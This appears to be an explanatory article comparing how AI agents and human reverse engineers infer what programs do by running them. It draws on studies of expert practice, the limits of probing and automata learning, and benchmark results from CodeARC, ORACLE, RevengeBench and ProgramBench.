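# How well AI agents work out what software does by running it, compared with human reverse engineers

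## What it means to study a program from the outside

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does, and how, without its source code or documentation. Security analysts do it to malware, companies to old systems whose developers have left, and programmers to unpublished file formats and network protocols. It has traditionally been slow work for skilled people with specialised tools, but language models can now do part of it. An agent, meaning a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, can run an unfamiliar program hundreds of times, study the results and write its own version. How well agents do this, and how they compare with human reverse engineers, depends a good deal on what each is allowed to examine.

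Programmers write source code, which is text that other people can read. A compiler translates it into machine code, and users usually receive only the resulting file, called the binary. The translation drops the comments and, in most released programs, the names of functions and variables, so a function named "check_password" in the source code appears in the binary only as a numbered address.

### Probing, tracing and reading

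A black box is a system whose inner workings an investigator cannot read, though they can choose its inputs and observe its outputs. A probe is a run of the program, or a request to a service, made to learn how it behaves. The evidence is whatever the investigator can observe from the probe, such as printed text, error messages, exit codes, new files and the time taken. A web service is a black box to its users because its code is on someone else's machine. Test designers can make an ordinary program a black box by granting execute-only access, which lets the investigator run the file but not read or disassemble it.

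Dynamic analysis also means running the program, usually with tools attached. A debugger pauses the program at a chosen instruction and lets the analyst inspect or change its memory. A tracer records events, such as each time the program opens a file. Strictly speaking, black-box probing is dynamic analysis without these tools, which expose internal steps that don't affect the output.

Static analysis means studying the code without running it. A disassembler lists the machine instructions in readable form, and a decompiler turns them into approximate source code. The analyst can see the whole program, including branches that almost never execute, but has to work out what values the variables would hold. Malware writers also often pack their binaries, storing the real code in scrambled form until it runs, which leaves the analyst little to read.

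Suppose an investigator finds an undocumented command-line utility that takes in a line of text and prints a line of text. Given "red" and "green" separated by two spaces, it prints them with one space between them. The investigator guesses that it collapses repeated spaces. Three tabs also come back as one space, so the investigator widens the hypothesis to any run of blank characters, and twenty more ordinary lines fit it. Then an empty line produces the word "(none)" and an error code, and a line of 5,000 characters comes back with its double spaces intact. The investigator could not have predicted either exception from the first twenty results. Finding the length limit takes about a dozen more probes, each halving the gap between a length that works and one that does not. The utility collapses blanks in lines of up to 4,096 characters and leaves longer lines unchanged. The investigator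 still doesn't know whether it counts characters or bytes, but could find out by testing a line near the limit that includes a few accented letters.

With a decompiler, the same person would probably have found a comparison with 4,096 within minutes, with the text "(none)" beside it. They might then have misread what the program was counting, but running it once would have corrected the mistake. This is why professionals seldom rely on a single method. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) note in *RE-Mind*, a study of how people read machine code, that reverse engineers often combine static and dynamic analysis. An agent with execute-only access can't use most of these techniques.

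### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called its scaffold, runs commands the model writes, returns the output as new text and prompts the model for the next step. The scaffold also records the session and limits the number of steps, the time or the money spent. An agent studying the text utility would work much as the person did, forming a hypothesis, choosing a probe, observing the result and revising the hypothesis. It can also write a short script that sends ten thousand lines to the utility in a few seconds, so for a small local program, choosing informative probes is usually harder than running enough of them.

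*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of small hidden functions, uses a very simple form of this loop. The agent starts with a few examples of inputs and outputs and can call the hidden function on new inputs. It can also submit a candidate program to a differential tester, a tool that runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for a disagreement. If the tester finds one, the agent receives that input with both outputs (a counterexample) and can try again. Function calls and submissions are each limited to a fixed number.

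Several functions can fit the same set of examples, and more examples of the same sort may not distinguish between them. Twenty lines with doubled spaces fit both "collapse spaces" and "collapse all blanks", but a test with a single tab distinguishes the two. A useful probe is therefore one for which the remaining hypotheses predict different results.

In many current tests, the agent writes its own program that is meant to behave like the original, which serves as the reference program. Examiners can run and score the rebuilt program. Rebuilding a program is a narrower achievement than understanding it in the usual sense, since the new version can match the original's behaviour while working quite differently inside.

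### How human reverse engineers proceed

Few researchers have closely observed experts doing this work. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 people with at least three years' experience for *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020). Most of them hunted for vulnerabilities and the rest analysed malware. Each participant chose a program they had recently reverse engineered, opened the tools they had used and repeated the steps on a shared screen while the interviewer asked about each decision. The original jobs had taken between several hours and several weeks.

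The researchers found three phases. In the overview, analysts try to form a rough picture of the program and find places worth a closer look. Fifteen of the 16 began by listing the text strings in the binary and the library functions it calls, and seven ran the program to see how it behaved in ordinary use. One of them started a commercial program, saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version, and searched the disassembled code for its text, expecting the licence check to be nearby.

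Analysts next scan sub-components, skimming the functions they have picked out for what the researchers call beacons, patterns that an experienced reader recognises at once. For example, a list of well-known websites followed by attempts to connect to each usually means that the program is checking for an internet connection. Skimming raises specific questions, which analysts then test with focused experiments. Thirteen of the participants ran the code under chosen conditions to see whether it did what they expected, and twelve used a debugger. Eight rewrote a piece of the program in a high-level language and compared its outputs with the original's, which is close to the task in a benchmark where an agent must rebuild a program. One analyst, who suspected that some malware used the Blowfish cipher, ran the malware and a public implementation of the cipher on the same file of zeros and compared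 the results. Analysts use what they learn to refine their questions, then return to scanning.

Fourteen of the 16 reverse engineers switched between static and dynamic views at least once, typically reading the code early and running the program later. They read line by line mainly when the passage was short or the program was hard to run, and the interviewer never saw anyone read more than 50 lines that way. Votipka and colleagues caution that their counts cover only what people mentioned or demonstrated, so some people may have used techniques that weren't counted. The study also did not measure how often these methods lead to a correct answer.

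Mantovani and colleagues did measure performance, on a narrower task. They recorded 72 people solving two exercises in an online disassembler, with no debugger, no decompiler and no way to run the programs. The site blurred everything except the block of instructions under the mouse pointer, so it could log what each person read and for how long. The programs were small, at 146 and 207 lines of source code. Participants had to work out what input would make each one print a success message. In the first exercise, a network server printed the message once three clients had connected. The ban on execution changed the task, since someone who could run the server might have found the answer by connecting a few times.

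The 33 experts took an average of 92 minutes to complete both exercises, and the 39 novices took 340. This gap is partly a result of how the researchers defined the groups, since they counted everyone who finished within 172 minutes as an expert. The averages also leave out 23 volunteers who did not complete both exercises successfully. The record of what people read is more informative. Much of the experts' skill seems to lie in deciding what not to read. The two programs contained 155 blocks of code, of which 94 lay on the path to a solution. The median expert never opened 24 of the 155 blocks, compared with 6 for the median novice. Experts dismissed about 22% of the blocks after a single glance of under two seconds, while novices dismissed 7% that way.

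The two studies differ on whether experts begin with an overview of the code. Earlier research on programmers treats visiting 70% of the code in the first 30% of the time as the mark of an initial survey. Only 36% of the experts in the online exercises did this, and the fastest did not. The size of the programs probably explains most of the difference, since an overview is more useful when there are thousands of functions to choose from. The blurred screen may also have discouraged quick looks around. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that allowed only static analysis, found that the strongest agents jump across a binary and seldom return to a function, whereas people revisit functions constantly.

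### What a finite number of probes can establish

Even the best investigator cannot learn everything about a program by running it, and reading the code can sometimes fill the gap. An engineer can load a bridge at a few critical points and predict how it will behave in between, because physical behaviour mostly changes smoothly. But a line of 4,096 characters and one of 4,097 can take entirely different routes through a program, as they do in the text utility. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, takes this contrast from the computer scientist John Rushby, who concluded that tests give information only about the cases run.

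Random probing can easily miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears with probability p in each probe, and the probes are independent, the chance that n probes all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 probes, there is a 63% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears on average once in a thousand probes. For one that appears once in a million, the chance is 0.1%, and raising it to 95% would take about three million probes.

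The same formula also gives an upper bound on how common exceptions are. If n random probes have all agreed with the hypothesis, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the exception rate p that would still have a 5% chance of going unnoticed. This rate is roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. A thousand clean probes therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of disagreement. The bound applies only to inputs generated the same way as the probes. If every random line has fewer than 80 characters, the probes never trigger the rule for long lines, no matter how many are run.

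Random probing is very unlikely to find deliberately hidden behaviour. A secret command of eight printable ASCII characters is one of 95^8 possibilities, about 6.6 × 10^15. Trying them all at a million probes a second would take about 210 years, while someone reading the binary might find the command in an afternoon.

Statistical methods let an investigator do somewhat better than counting clean probes, by estimating from the test results how much is probably still missing. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats testing like an ecologist's survey, in which each distinct behaviour is a species and each test input a specimen. If f₁ behaviours have appeared exactly once in n tests, the Good–Turing estimator puts the probability that the next test will show something new at f₁/n. Twelve such behaviours after 1,000 tests suggest a probability of 1.2%, and the inverse of that probability gives an expected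 wait of about 83 more tests.

Böhme argues that Rushby is too pessimistic, since typical programs do not resemble the contrived counterexamples and such estimators have performed well in trials. But he also lists conditions that matter here. Interesting behaviour may appear only if a file starts with a "magic number", a fixed sequence the program requires before it will process the rest. A program that remembers earlier inputs breaks the assumption that tests are independent, unless the tester restores exactly the same state before each one. The samples also have to be random, and an agent's probes are not. In this respect an agent most resembles a greybox fuzzer, an automatic tester that watches which code each input reaches and uses that to choose further inputs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that existing estimates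 significantly understate the risk of undiscovered bugs in greybox fuzzing. An agent that tries the empty line and the enormous line first is much more likely than a random generator to find the utility's exceptions, but the 3/n bound does not apply to its results.

### Guarantees from automata learning

Active automata learning, a branch of computer science, offers proofs that a model inferred from probes is complete if certain assumptions hold. It deals with automata, idealised machines that are always in one of a finite number of states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state, which may be the same one. An algorithm chooses the inputs and reconstructs the states from the outputs.

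The classic algorithm, L*, comes from Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a learner that knows the full list of possible inputs and can ask a teacher two kinds of question. With a membership query, the learner probes how the machine responds to one sequence of inputs. With an equivalence query, it presents a complete hypothesis about the machine, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which the hypothesis and the machine differ.

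For example, a box might have one button that clicks when pressed, except that every third press rings a bell. After one press, the learner proposes a machine with a single state that always clicks. The teacher replies with a counterexample of three presses, the last of which rings. The learner then compares what the next two presses do from different starting points. They give click–click at the start, click–ring after one press and ring–click after two, so these must be three different states. After three presses the responses match those at the start, so the learner treats this as the first state again and proposes a machine with three states, which is correct. L* keeps a table of such comparisons. The original algorithm handles only machines that answer yes or no, but the same idea applies here. Each counterexample reveals at least one state missing from the hypothesis, so a machine with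 n states needs at most n hypotheses, and the number of probes grows only polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

A real black box usually comes with no teacher who knows the answer, as *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) points out, so researchers replace the equivalence query with a batch of tests. The tests can be random, but then the 3/n bound applies again, and it depends on how the tester draws the samples. The W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends, is more systematic. For every state in the hypothesis, the tester takes a sequence that reaches it, adds every possible sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs, and finishes with sequences that distinguish the states. If the black box passes and has at most k more states than the hypothesis, the two agree on all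 of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

Both the guarantee and the number of tests depend on k. For the box with the bell, k = 2 is enough to expose the one-state hypothesis, because the tests then include three presses in a row. If the bell rang only on the thousandth press, the tester would have to allow for 999 extra states. With one button that still takes only about a thousand presses, but with more buttons, each further press multiplies the number of sequences by the number of buttons. A program that reads one character at a time and reacts only to a secret eight-character word needs eight states to track how much of the word it has seen. To get the guarantee for this program, a tester who starts from a one-state hypothesis must set k to 7 and therefore try all 6.6 × 10^15 strings of eight characters, as many as in a brute-force search.

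Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) note in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that for any finite test suite, it is possible to construct a different machine that passes it. The method also requires that the machine respond consistently and that the learner be able to reset it. Within those limits, researchers have used the method to learn models of network protocols, smart cards and parts of the version-control program Git. Learning a complete model of a large real system in a day is often still infeasible, and most of the effort goes into testing hypotheses, not forming them. Kruger and colleagues cut the number of interactions by a factor of ten or more by specifying in advance which inputs lead only to errors. Human experts and language models start with much informal knowledge of this kind, about what text utilities and network servers usually do. This knowledge makes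 their probing efficient, but it can mislead them when a program is unusual.

General programs are even harder to study than finite automata. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, even with the source code of both, so Wei and colleagues point out that a perfect checker for an agent's answers cannot exist. Some benchmarks instead use a differential tester, which searches for inputs on which the particular program an agent submitted disagrees with the reference program. Others use held-out tests, a fixed set of inputs and expected outputs that the agent never sees. Passing either check shows only that the rebuilt program matched the reference program on the inputs tested.

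## Inferring small hidden functions and rules

In the smallest tests of black-box investigation, a model has to work out a single hidden rule or a function of a few lines. Writing out the answer takes little work, so the model's score depends mainly on which probes it chooses and what it concludes from the results. Researchers published three such tests in 2025, with results for models that are now several generations old. A fourth, from June 2026, uses longer hidden programs that play games.

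Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, hid three kinds of rule for a model to work out. The first was a set of 100 small programs that take a list of whole numbers and return a result, such as the third number in the list. The second was a set of 46 formal languages, which are rules that allow some strings of letters and forbid others. A simple one allows any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The third was an equation from economics, U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r), for the value a shopper gets from a basket containing an amount xᵢ of each good. The model was told only which of two baskets the shopper preferred, and had to work out the weights aᵢ and the exponent r.

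For CodeARC, Wei and colleagues took 1,114 Python functions from public collections of programming exercises. A typical one is about ten lines long.

### An informative query and an uninformative one

Suppose a hidden program returns the third number in a list. After seeing a few examples, an investigator is considering whether it returns the third number or the third smallest. The query [77, 70, 75, 36] can't distinguish these hypotheses, because 75 is both the third number and the third smallest. The query [61, 45, 74, 27, 64] can, because its third number is 74 and its third smallest is 61.

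In this case the investigator hardly needs to choose the inputs. In a random list of n different numbers, the third number is also the third smallest with probability 1/n, so a random list of five distinguishes the hypotheses four times out of five. The chance that ten such lists all fail to distinguish them is about one in ten million.

Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, saw dozens of random examples of this program and answered that it sorts the list and returns the third smallest number. Checking that answer against the first example would have ruled it out, because the program had returned 5 for [97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51], where the third smallest number is 51.

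### Chosen queries and passive data

Geng and colleagues tested how much it helps GPT-4o to choose its own queries. In the passive condition, it saw between 2 and 100 random examples and then described the rule. In the active condition, it started with 10 random examples and had up to 50 turns. On each turn it could try a new input, test a prediction or stop. An earlier version of GPT-4o graded the descriptions of programs and languages out of ten, and the researchers scored the equations by how close their parameters were to the true ones.

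With passive data, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples. Bayesian inference, which gives every candidate rule a probability and updates it with each example, kept improving up to 100 examples, so the data contained information that GPT-4o was not extracting. The comparison is demanding because the Bayesian programs started with a set of candidates that was sure to include the right answer. When GPT-4o chose its own queries, it improved steadily on all three kinds of rule.

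This does not seem to be because the chosen queries were more informative than random ones. When the researchers gave the same queries and answers to the Bayesian programs, the programs did not consistently do better than with random data. GPT-4o also did worse when it received the data as ready-made examples than when it had collected the data itself. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, did best with its own queries. With GPT-4o's data, it did about as well as with random examples, or slightly better.

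Geng and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes partly from testing one's own hypotheses, and they point to similar findings about human learners. However, the models that received the data second-hand did not get the analysis GPT-4o wrote once every five queries. With that analysis, GPT-4o's active score was 50.8 out of 100 on programs and 34.7 on formal languages, compared with 43.4 and 24.1 without it. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the benefit of choosing queries from the benefit of analyzing the answers.

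A simpler explanation for part of the gain on formal languages may be that the passive examples were all strings the rule allows, while a model with queries could also try forbidden ones and learn where the rule stops. In causal problems, too, observation alone may not be enough. If two quantities rise and fall together, it may never show which one drives the other, though changing one of them can. The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) therefore has models work both with observations alone and with experiments of their own.

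Choosing queries did not help GPT-4o in a further test, where the hidden rule was the winning condition of a board game. Each query required it to set up a board, propose a move and predict the result, and Geng and colleagues suspect that combining these steps was too hard for it.

CodeARC comes closer to measuring the practical value of queries, because the agent has to produce a working function. The agent starts with ten input-output pairs and may see at most 30 in total. It can submit a function to the differential tester only twice, so it can use at most one counterexample.

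Wei and colleagues tested 18 models. The best was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which is trained to reason at length before answering. Raising the limit from 10 pairs to 30 increased its success rate from 51.3% to 56.1%, and that of its predecessor, o1-mini, from 43.7% to 50.5%. These gains are modest, perhaps because models often left queries unused. On the version of the benchmark without function names, o3-mini used only 16 pairs on average, while the weakest model used nearly all 30 and solved 4.8% of the problems.

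Counterexamples seem to have mattered more. The first function that o3-mini wrote fitted all ten initial examples in 67.6% of cases but passed the differential tester in only 38.9%. By the end of its budget, it had solved 56.1%. One model had to reproduce a function that checks whether all the items in a list are different. It tried some edge cases and wrote a version that compares the items in pairs, which fitted every result so far. The tester then found a list on which the original crashed and the new version did not. The model worked out from the error message that the original puts the items into a set, a Python structure that accepts only certain types of item. Its second version passed.

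Seeing function names also helped the models, because a name such as "is_palindrome" is a strong hint about what the function does. With the names hidden, o3-mini's success rate fell from 59.5% to 52.7%, and GPT-4o's from 37.8% to 28.7%. Hiding the names does not rule out contamination, because the exercises are public and a model that has seen one in training may recognise it from its inputs and outputs.

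### Overcomplication and overlooking

Geng and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's errors with passive data. For each kind of rule, two experts read 20 answers that had scored below 2 out of 10. Two failures were common: overcomplication, in which the model reads too much into the data and proposes a rule more elaborate than the true one, and overlooking, in which it makes too little use of the data and gives a vague or poorly supported answer.

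| Hidden rule | Overcomplication | Overlooking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 17 | 3 or fewer | 3 or fewer |
| Formal languages | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Equation | 4 or fewer | 16 | 4 or fewer |

The answer about the third smallest number is one of their examples of overcomplication, since it adds a sorting step that the program doesn't have. It could equally count as overlooking, because the model didn't account for examples that contradicted its answer. A clearer case of overlooking is a language where every string is three copies of a shorter string. GPT-4o answered that the strings contain repeated patterns, which is true but omits that there are three copies.

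For the equation, GPT-4o described a sensible procedure for fitting the parameters but did not carry it out. It never put the observed baskets into the formula, and it gave weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 when the true ones were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. An agent that can run code could fit the parameters with a short script, so this failure may matter less today.

Queries helped with both problems. For programs, where overcomplication was the usual failure, they helped most with the simplest rules. For the equation, where overlooking was more common, they helped most when there were many goods.

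### How models choose the next probe

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, looked more closely at the choice of probes. Their benchmark, ORACLE, has 96 hidden systems of six types. A model can:

- run a hidden algorithm on chosen inputs and inspect its variables at set points
- set the inputs of a logic circuit and see the output of every gate
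- choose a moment in time and learn where the objects in a mechanical system are
- submit text to a cipher and receive the encrypted version
- make guesses in a puzzle, such as one in which it must find a hidden word
- play a game against an opponent with a hidden strategy, then try to beat it

The model sees some of the inner steps of the algorithms and circuits, so these are not strictly black boxes. After 10 or 20 probes, the model has to predict the system's output for new inputs, solve the puzzle or play the opponent again. In July and August 2025, the researchers tested 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. With 10 probes, OpenAI's o3 came first in five of the six types.

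The main finding was that models rarely adapted their probes to what they had learned. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini probed circuits and ciphers under two conditions. In one, the model saw each answer before choosing the next probe, and in the other it chose all its probes before seeing any answers. A model that uses earlier answers to choose later probes should do worse in the second condition, but all three scored about the same in both. Telling models to reflect on earlier answers and keep their strategy efficient made no consistent difference. *ACED-Bench* (2026) cites a related result from other researchers, in which agents behaved much the same even when the feedback was shuffled.

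Gemini's probes of one zigzag cipher were wasteful. In its usual form, this cipher only rearranges the letters of a message, so a single letter comes back unchanged. Gemini used four of its ten probes on single letters and most of the rest on short words such as "cat". One message of 26 different letters would have shown where the cipher moved each one.

The circuits are less clear evidence of poor planning. Yin and colleagues criticise o4-mini for switching on a circuit's eight inputs one at a time, in order, but they recommend starting this way in their own analysis of how few probes a circuit needs. They also show that if there are |H| possible systems and each probe has |Y| possible answers, identifying the right system takes at least log₂|H| / log₂|Y| probes in the worst case. There are about 10¹² possible circuits with four inputs and eight gates, so identifying one takes about 40 bits.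 Each probe returns eight bits, so the minimum is five probes.

The circuit that o4-mini failed to work out was built around XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. OR gives 1 when at least one is on, so the two operations differ only when both inputs are on. Only one of o4-mini's ten probes had two inputs on. It began with a reasonable fixed plan but did not change the plan when it needed to distinguish XOR from OR.

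ORACLE is also the only one of these four tests with a human baseline. Students of mathematics, physics and computer science from several leading universities tried some of the same systems. After ten probes, they and the best model achieved the following accuracy:

| Hidden system | Students, easy | Best model, easy | Students, hard | Best model, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 96% | 78% | 3% | 53% |
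| Circuits | 67% | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| Mechanical systems | 100% | 62% | 100% | 27% |
| Ciphers | 100% | 64% | 67% | 0% |
| Puzzles | 100% | 83% | 100% | 36% |
| Game strategies | 88% | 79% | 65% | 35% |

The students were clearly ahead on mechanical systems, ciphers and puzzles, and solved some systems in about five probes. Yin and colleagues write that people did much better on everything except algorithms, but the circuit results are mixed. With 20 probes and two attempts at each answer, the best model reached 83% on hard circuits, while the students stayed at 67%.

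This comparison is rough because the students tried only two to five systems in seven of the twelve categories, and Yin and colleagues don't report how many students took part. The models also couldn't run code. The researchers blame weak arithmetic for much of the models' trouble with mechanical systems, and an agent with a calculator or scripting tool would largely avoid that problem.

### Reconstructing game-playing programs

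*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) gave agents longer programs to work out and tools to do it with. Each of the 75 hidden programs is a policy, meaning it chooses a move for every situation in a game. The programs, which language models wrote for a programming tournament, are 29 to 443 lines long. There are 15 for each of five games: BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food on a grid; Halite and RobotRumble, in which each player commands many units; RoboCode, a tank battle; and poker.

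To probe the hidden policy, the agent has to write an opponent, let the policy play against it and study the moves. Each probe is therefore a small programming job. The agent can't set up a position directly and can only influence which ones come up through the opponent it writes.

The agent works over five rounds. In each round, it sees the policy play 20 games against other programs and gets a list of the positions where the agent's current reconstruction would have moved differently. The agent then has 30 steps to analyse the games and edit its code, and may use up to five probes.

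To score a reconstruction, the researchers give it positions the hidden policy met in other games and measure how far its moves are from the policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In BattleSnake, a move is either the same (0) or different (1). In poker, a bet of 90 chips is very close to a bet of 100, while folding is as far from either as possible. The agent's score is 1 − D/D₀, where D₀ is the average distance for the simple starter program and D is the lowest average the agent reaches in any round. An agent that reduces the average distance from 0.50 to 0.15 scores 0.7, meaning it has closed 70% of the gap.

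This scoring is somewhat generous because it counts the agent's best version even if a later edit made it worse. That happened with 16% to 55% of the policies, depending on the model.

Twelve models using the same simple scaffold closed between 34% and 72% of the gap, and GPT-5 closed the most. Near-perfect reconstructions were rare. GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting produced the most, closing at least 99% of the gap for 7 of the 75 policies. Policies that played better were not noticeably harder to reconstruct.

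The scaffold and the amount of reasoning made a large difference. GPT-5.5's average distance was 0.15 with the simple scaffold and low reasoning effort. It fell to 0.12 with Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, and to 0.08 with Codex and high effort, which closed 83% of the gap.

Designed experiments added much less. Rahmani and colleagues ran four models with and without probes:

| Model | Average distance, observation only | Average distance, with probes |
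|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The paper reports that probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but its table of distances shows that probing did worse in five. The average gain was only 0.013.

Chance could account for some of these differences. Gemma ran five times on every policy, and its final distance on a given Halite policy had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across runs. If other models vary as much, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two averages over 15 policies by about 0.075, which is more than GPT-5's gain of 0.06 from probing on Halite. The comparison uses each run's best distance, which probably varies less than the final one, but the smaller gains are still doubtful. DeepSeek's result is more convincing because it improved in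 all five games. Even so, probes gave the agents extra games to study, and the agents without probes got no extra games, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

Probing might add little here because the agents already had 100 games against varied opponents, which probably covered most of what the policies usually do. Many probes were also poor. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stood still or did nothing, which is unlikely to reveal much of a policy's behaviour. GPT-5, by contrast, wrote a cautious snake that avoided walls and occupied squares, which was meant to survive longer and produce a wider range of positions. Weaker models also wrote more probes that crashed or broke the rules, which used up the budget without producing any evidence.

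GPT-5 was also better at finding evidence in the games it had. In one BattleSnake run, it suspected that the policy heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves when there is a tie. To test this preference, it looked for a position in which a vertical and a horizontal move would both bring the snake closer to the food. Food directly above the snake wouldn't work, because only one move would bring the snake closer.

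Other failures had little to do with experimental design. The most active models ran out of steps in about 70% of rounds, often after repeatedly running an analysis script with the same bug. Grok 4.1 Fast submitted code that crashed during evaluation in 44% of its runs.

An imperfect reconstruction can still be useful. In a separate experiment, five models tried to write programs to beat some of the hidden policies. All five won more often when they had the reconstructed code than when they knew only the rules of the game, and more often still when they had the original source code. The weaker models generally benefited most. But the researchers chose the policies that agents had reconstructed best, so a typical reconstruction would probably help less. They did not test people on any of these tasks, so it is unknown whether a skilled programmer would design better probes or recover more of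 a policy from the same games.

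## Rebuilding 200 command-line programs from their behaviour: ProgramBench

The hidden programs in those tests had a few hundred lines at most. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole programs that people use in their daily work and asked for working replacements. Each of the 200 tasks is based on an open-source program that users run by typing commands in a terminal. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, the smallest 212 and the largest about 2.7 million. Well-known examples include jq, which searches and edits JSON data files; the SQLite database; the interpreter for the PHP programming language; and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video.

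The agent starts with the reference program and its user documentation. It can run the program on any input, but it cannot read the program's file or use the internet. It then has to write source code, in any programming language, and a script that builds it. Hidden tests compare the rebuilt program's behaviour with the original's, including the text it prints, its exit code and the files it creates. A task counts as resolved only if the rebuilt program passes every test.

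Agents usually know from the documentation what a program is for and which commands and options exist, but they have to find out exactly how each one behaves. Yang and colleagues compare a probe to asking a product manager what should happen when a user chooses a certain option.

The instructions forbid disassemblers, tracers and any search for the original source code. They also forbid wrappers, which are short scripts that pass every command on to the original program. A wrapper would fail anyway, because the examiners delete all copies of the original before grading. Agents receive the images, audio files and spreadsheets that the tests use, since they might not be able to make these themselves. They have to write their own text inputs, including sample PHP programs for the PHP interpreter.

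### How an agent wrote the hidden tests

An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 80% of the final tests, and the rest came from the original programs' developers. Unlike the agents later evaluated on these tests, this agent could read the source code and any tests the developers had written. It ran each original program on many inputs and recorded the results as the expected answers. It also measured line coverage, the share of source lines that at least one test executes, and wrote more tests to reach the lines it had missed. The 200 tasks have 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per task.

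In a sample of 100 programs, the benchmark's tests covered an average of 79.7% of the lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' tests. Many of the developers' tests check single internal functions, so Yang and colleagues also looked at twelve projects with a dedicated set of tests for the whole program's behaviour. In those projects, the benchmark's tests covered 62% and the developers' tests 66%. Coverage was much lower for some large programs, at 47% for FFmpeg and 13% for doxygen, which produces documentation from source code. A rebuilt doxygen could therefore pass every test without reproducing behaviour that depends on the other 87% of the code. Even high coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests would reveal a mistake, because a test can execute a line without checking its effect.

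A test may also be so weak that almost any program passes it. If it runs a program with the option "--help" and checks only that the program exits normally, any program that doesn't crash will pass. The researchers therefore used a linter, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns, to flag tests that checked only the exit code, looked for a piece of text shorter than 15 characters or accepted either of two answers. The agent had to revise the flagged tests. The researchers then ran each test several times on the reference program and once on a dummy program, and discarded any test that the reference program did not pass consistently or that the dummy passed.

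Before this final step, the dummy passed an average of 3.7% of a task's tests with the linter and 18.5% without it. The stricter tests also lowered four leading models' scores by 20 to 30 percentage points, but did not change their ranking. ProgramBench pass rates therefore depend heavily on how the tests were written and are hard to compare with pass rates from other benchmarks.

Even the tests that remain can be less demanding than they look. One test for zstd, a compression tool, has the rebuilt program compress random bytes, checks that it accepts the resulting archive, then changes one byte and checks that it reports an error. Because the rebuilt program makes the archive itself, it could pass with a completely different file format from zstd's.

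### The first results

Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, all using mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. Each run could last up to 1,000 steps or six hours, with no limit on cost. No model resolved any task, so the researchers also report how often a rebuilt program passed at least 95% of the tests, which they call "almost resolved".

| Model | Tasks almost resolved | Average share of tests passed | Average cost per task |
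|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 51.2% | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 52.0% | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 48.5% | $27.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 38.3% | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 36.6% | $1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 32.4% | $0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 30.0% | $0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 16.9% | $0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 15.9% | $0.03 |

Every task includes very simple tests, such as whether an option exists, and one failed test can point to a serious fault, according to the benchmark's website, ProgramBench (2026). An average of 51% therefore does not mean that the rebuilt programs did half of what the originals do. Averages are more useful for comparing groups of tasks. The researchers graded each program's difficulty by how much code it has and how many outside libraries it uses. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 74% of the tests on the 28 easy programs, 52%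 on the 143 medium ones and 25% on the 29 hard ones.

It's also hard to say how poor these results are by human standards, because nobody in the study attempted the tasks by hand. Yang and colleagues guess that an average task could take a person or a team days, and possibly weeks or months. The agents had six hours, and most used far less.

### How the agents spent their effort

The researchers categorised four models' actions by searching their commands for keywords. Probing the reference program made up 23% of Claude Opus 4.7's actions, the lowest share, and 34% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, the highest. Only writing code took a larger share, at 38% to 49%. The Claude models kept probing as they wrote, so they could check a detail when they needed it.

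GPT-5.4, by contrast, used a median of only 17 commands per task and wrote almost all of its code in a single step. (The paper gives the median share as 96% in one place and 100% in another.) In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. The human analysts whom Votipka and colleagues observed instead kept moving between experiments and new questions. An agent that writes its whole program at once has little chance to do this, because many questions about a program's behaviour come up only when someone tries to reproduce it.

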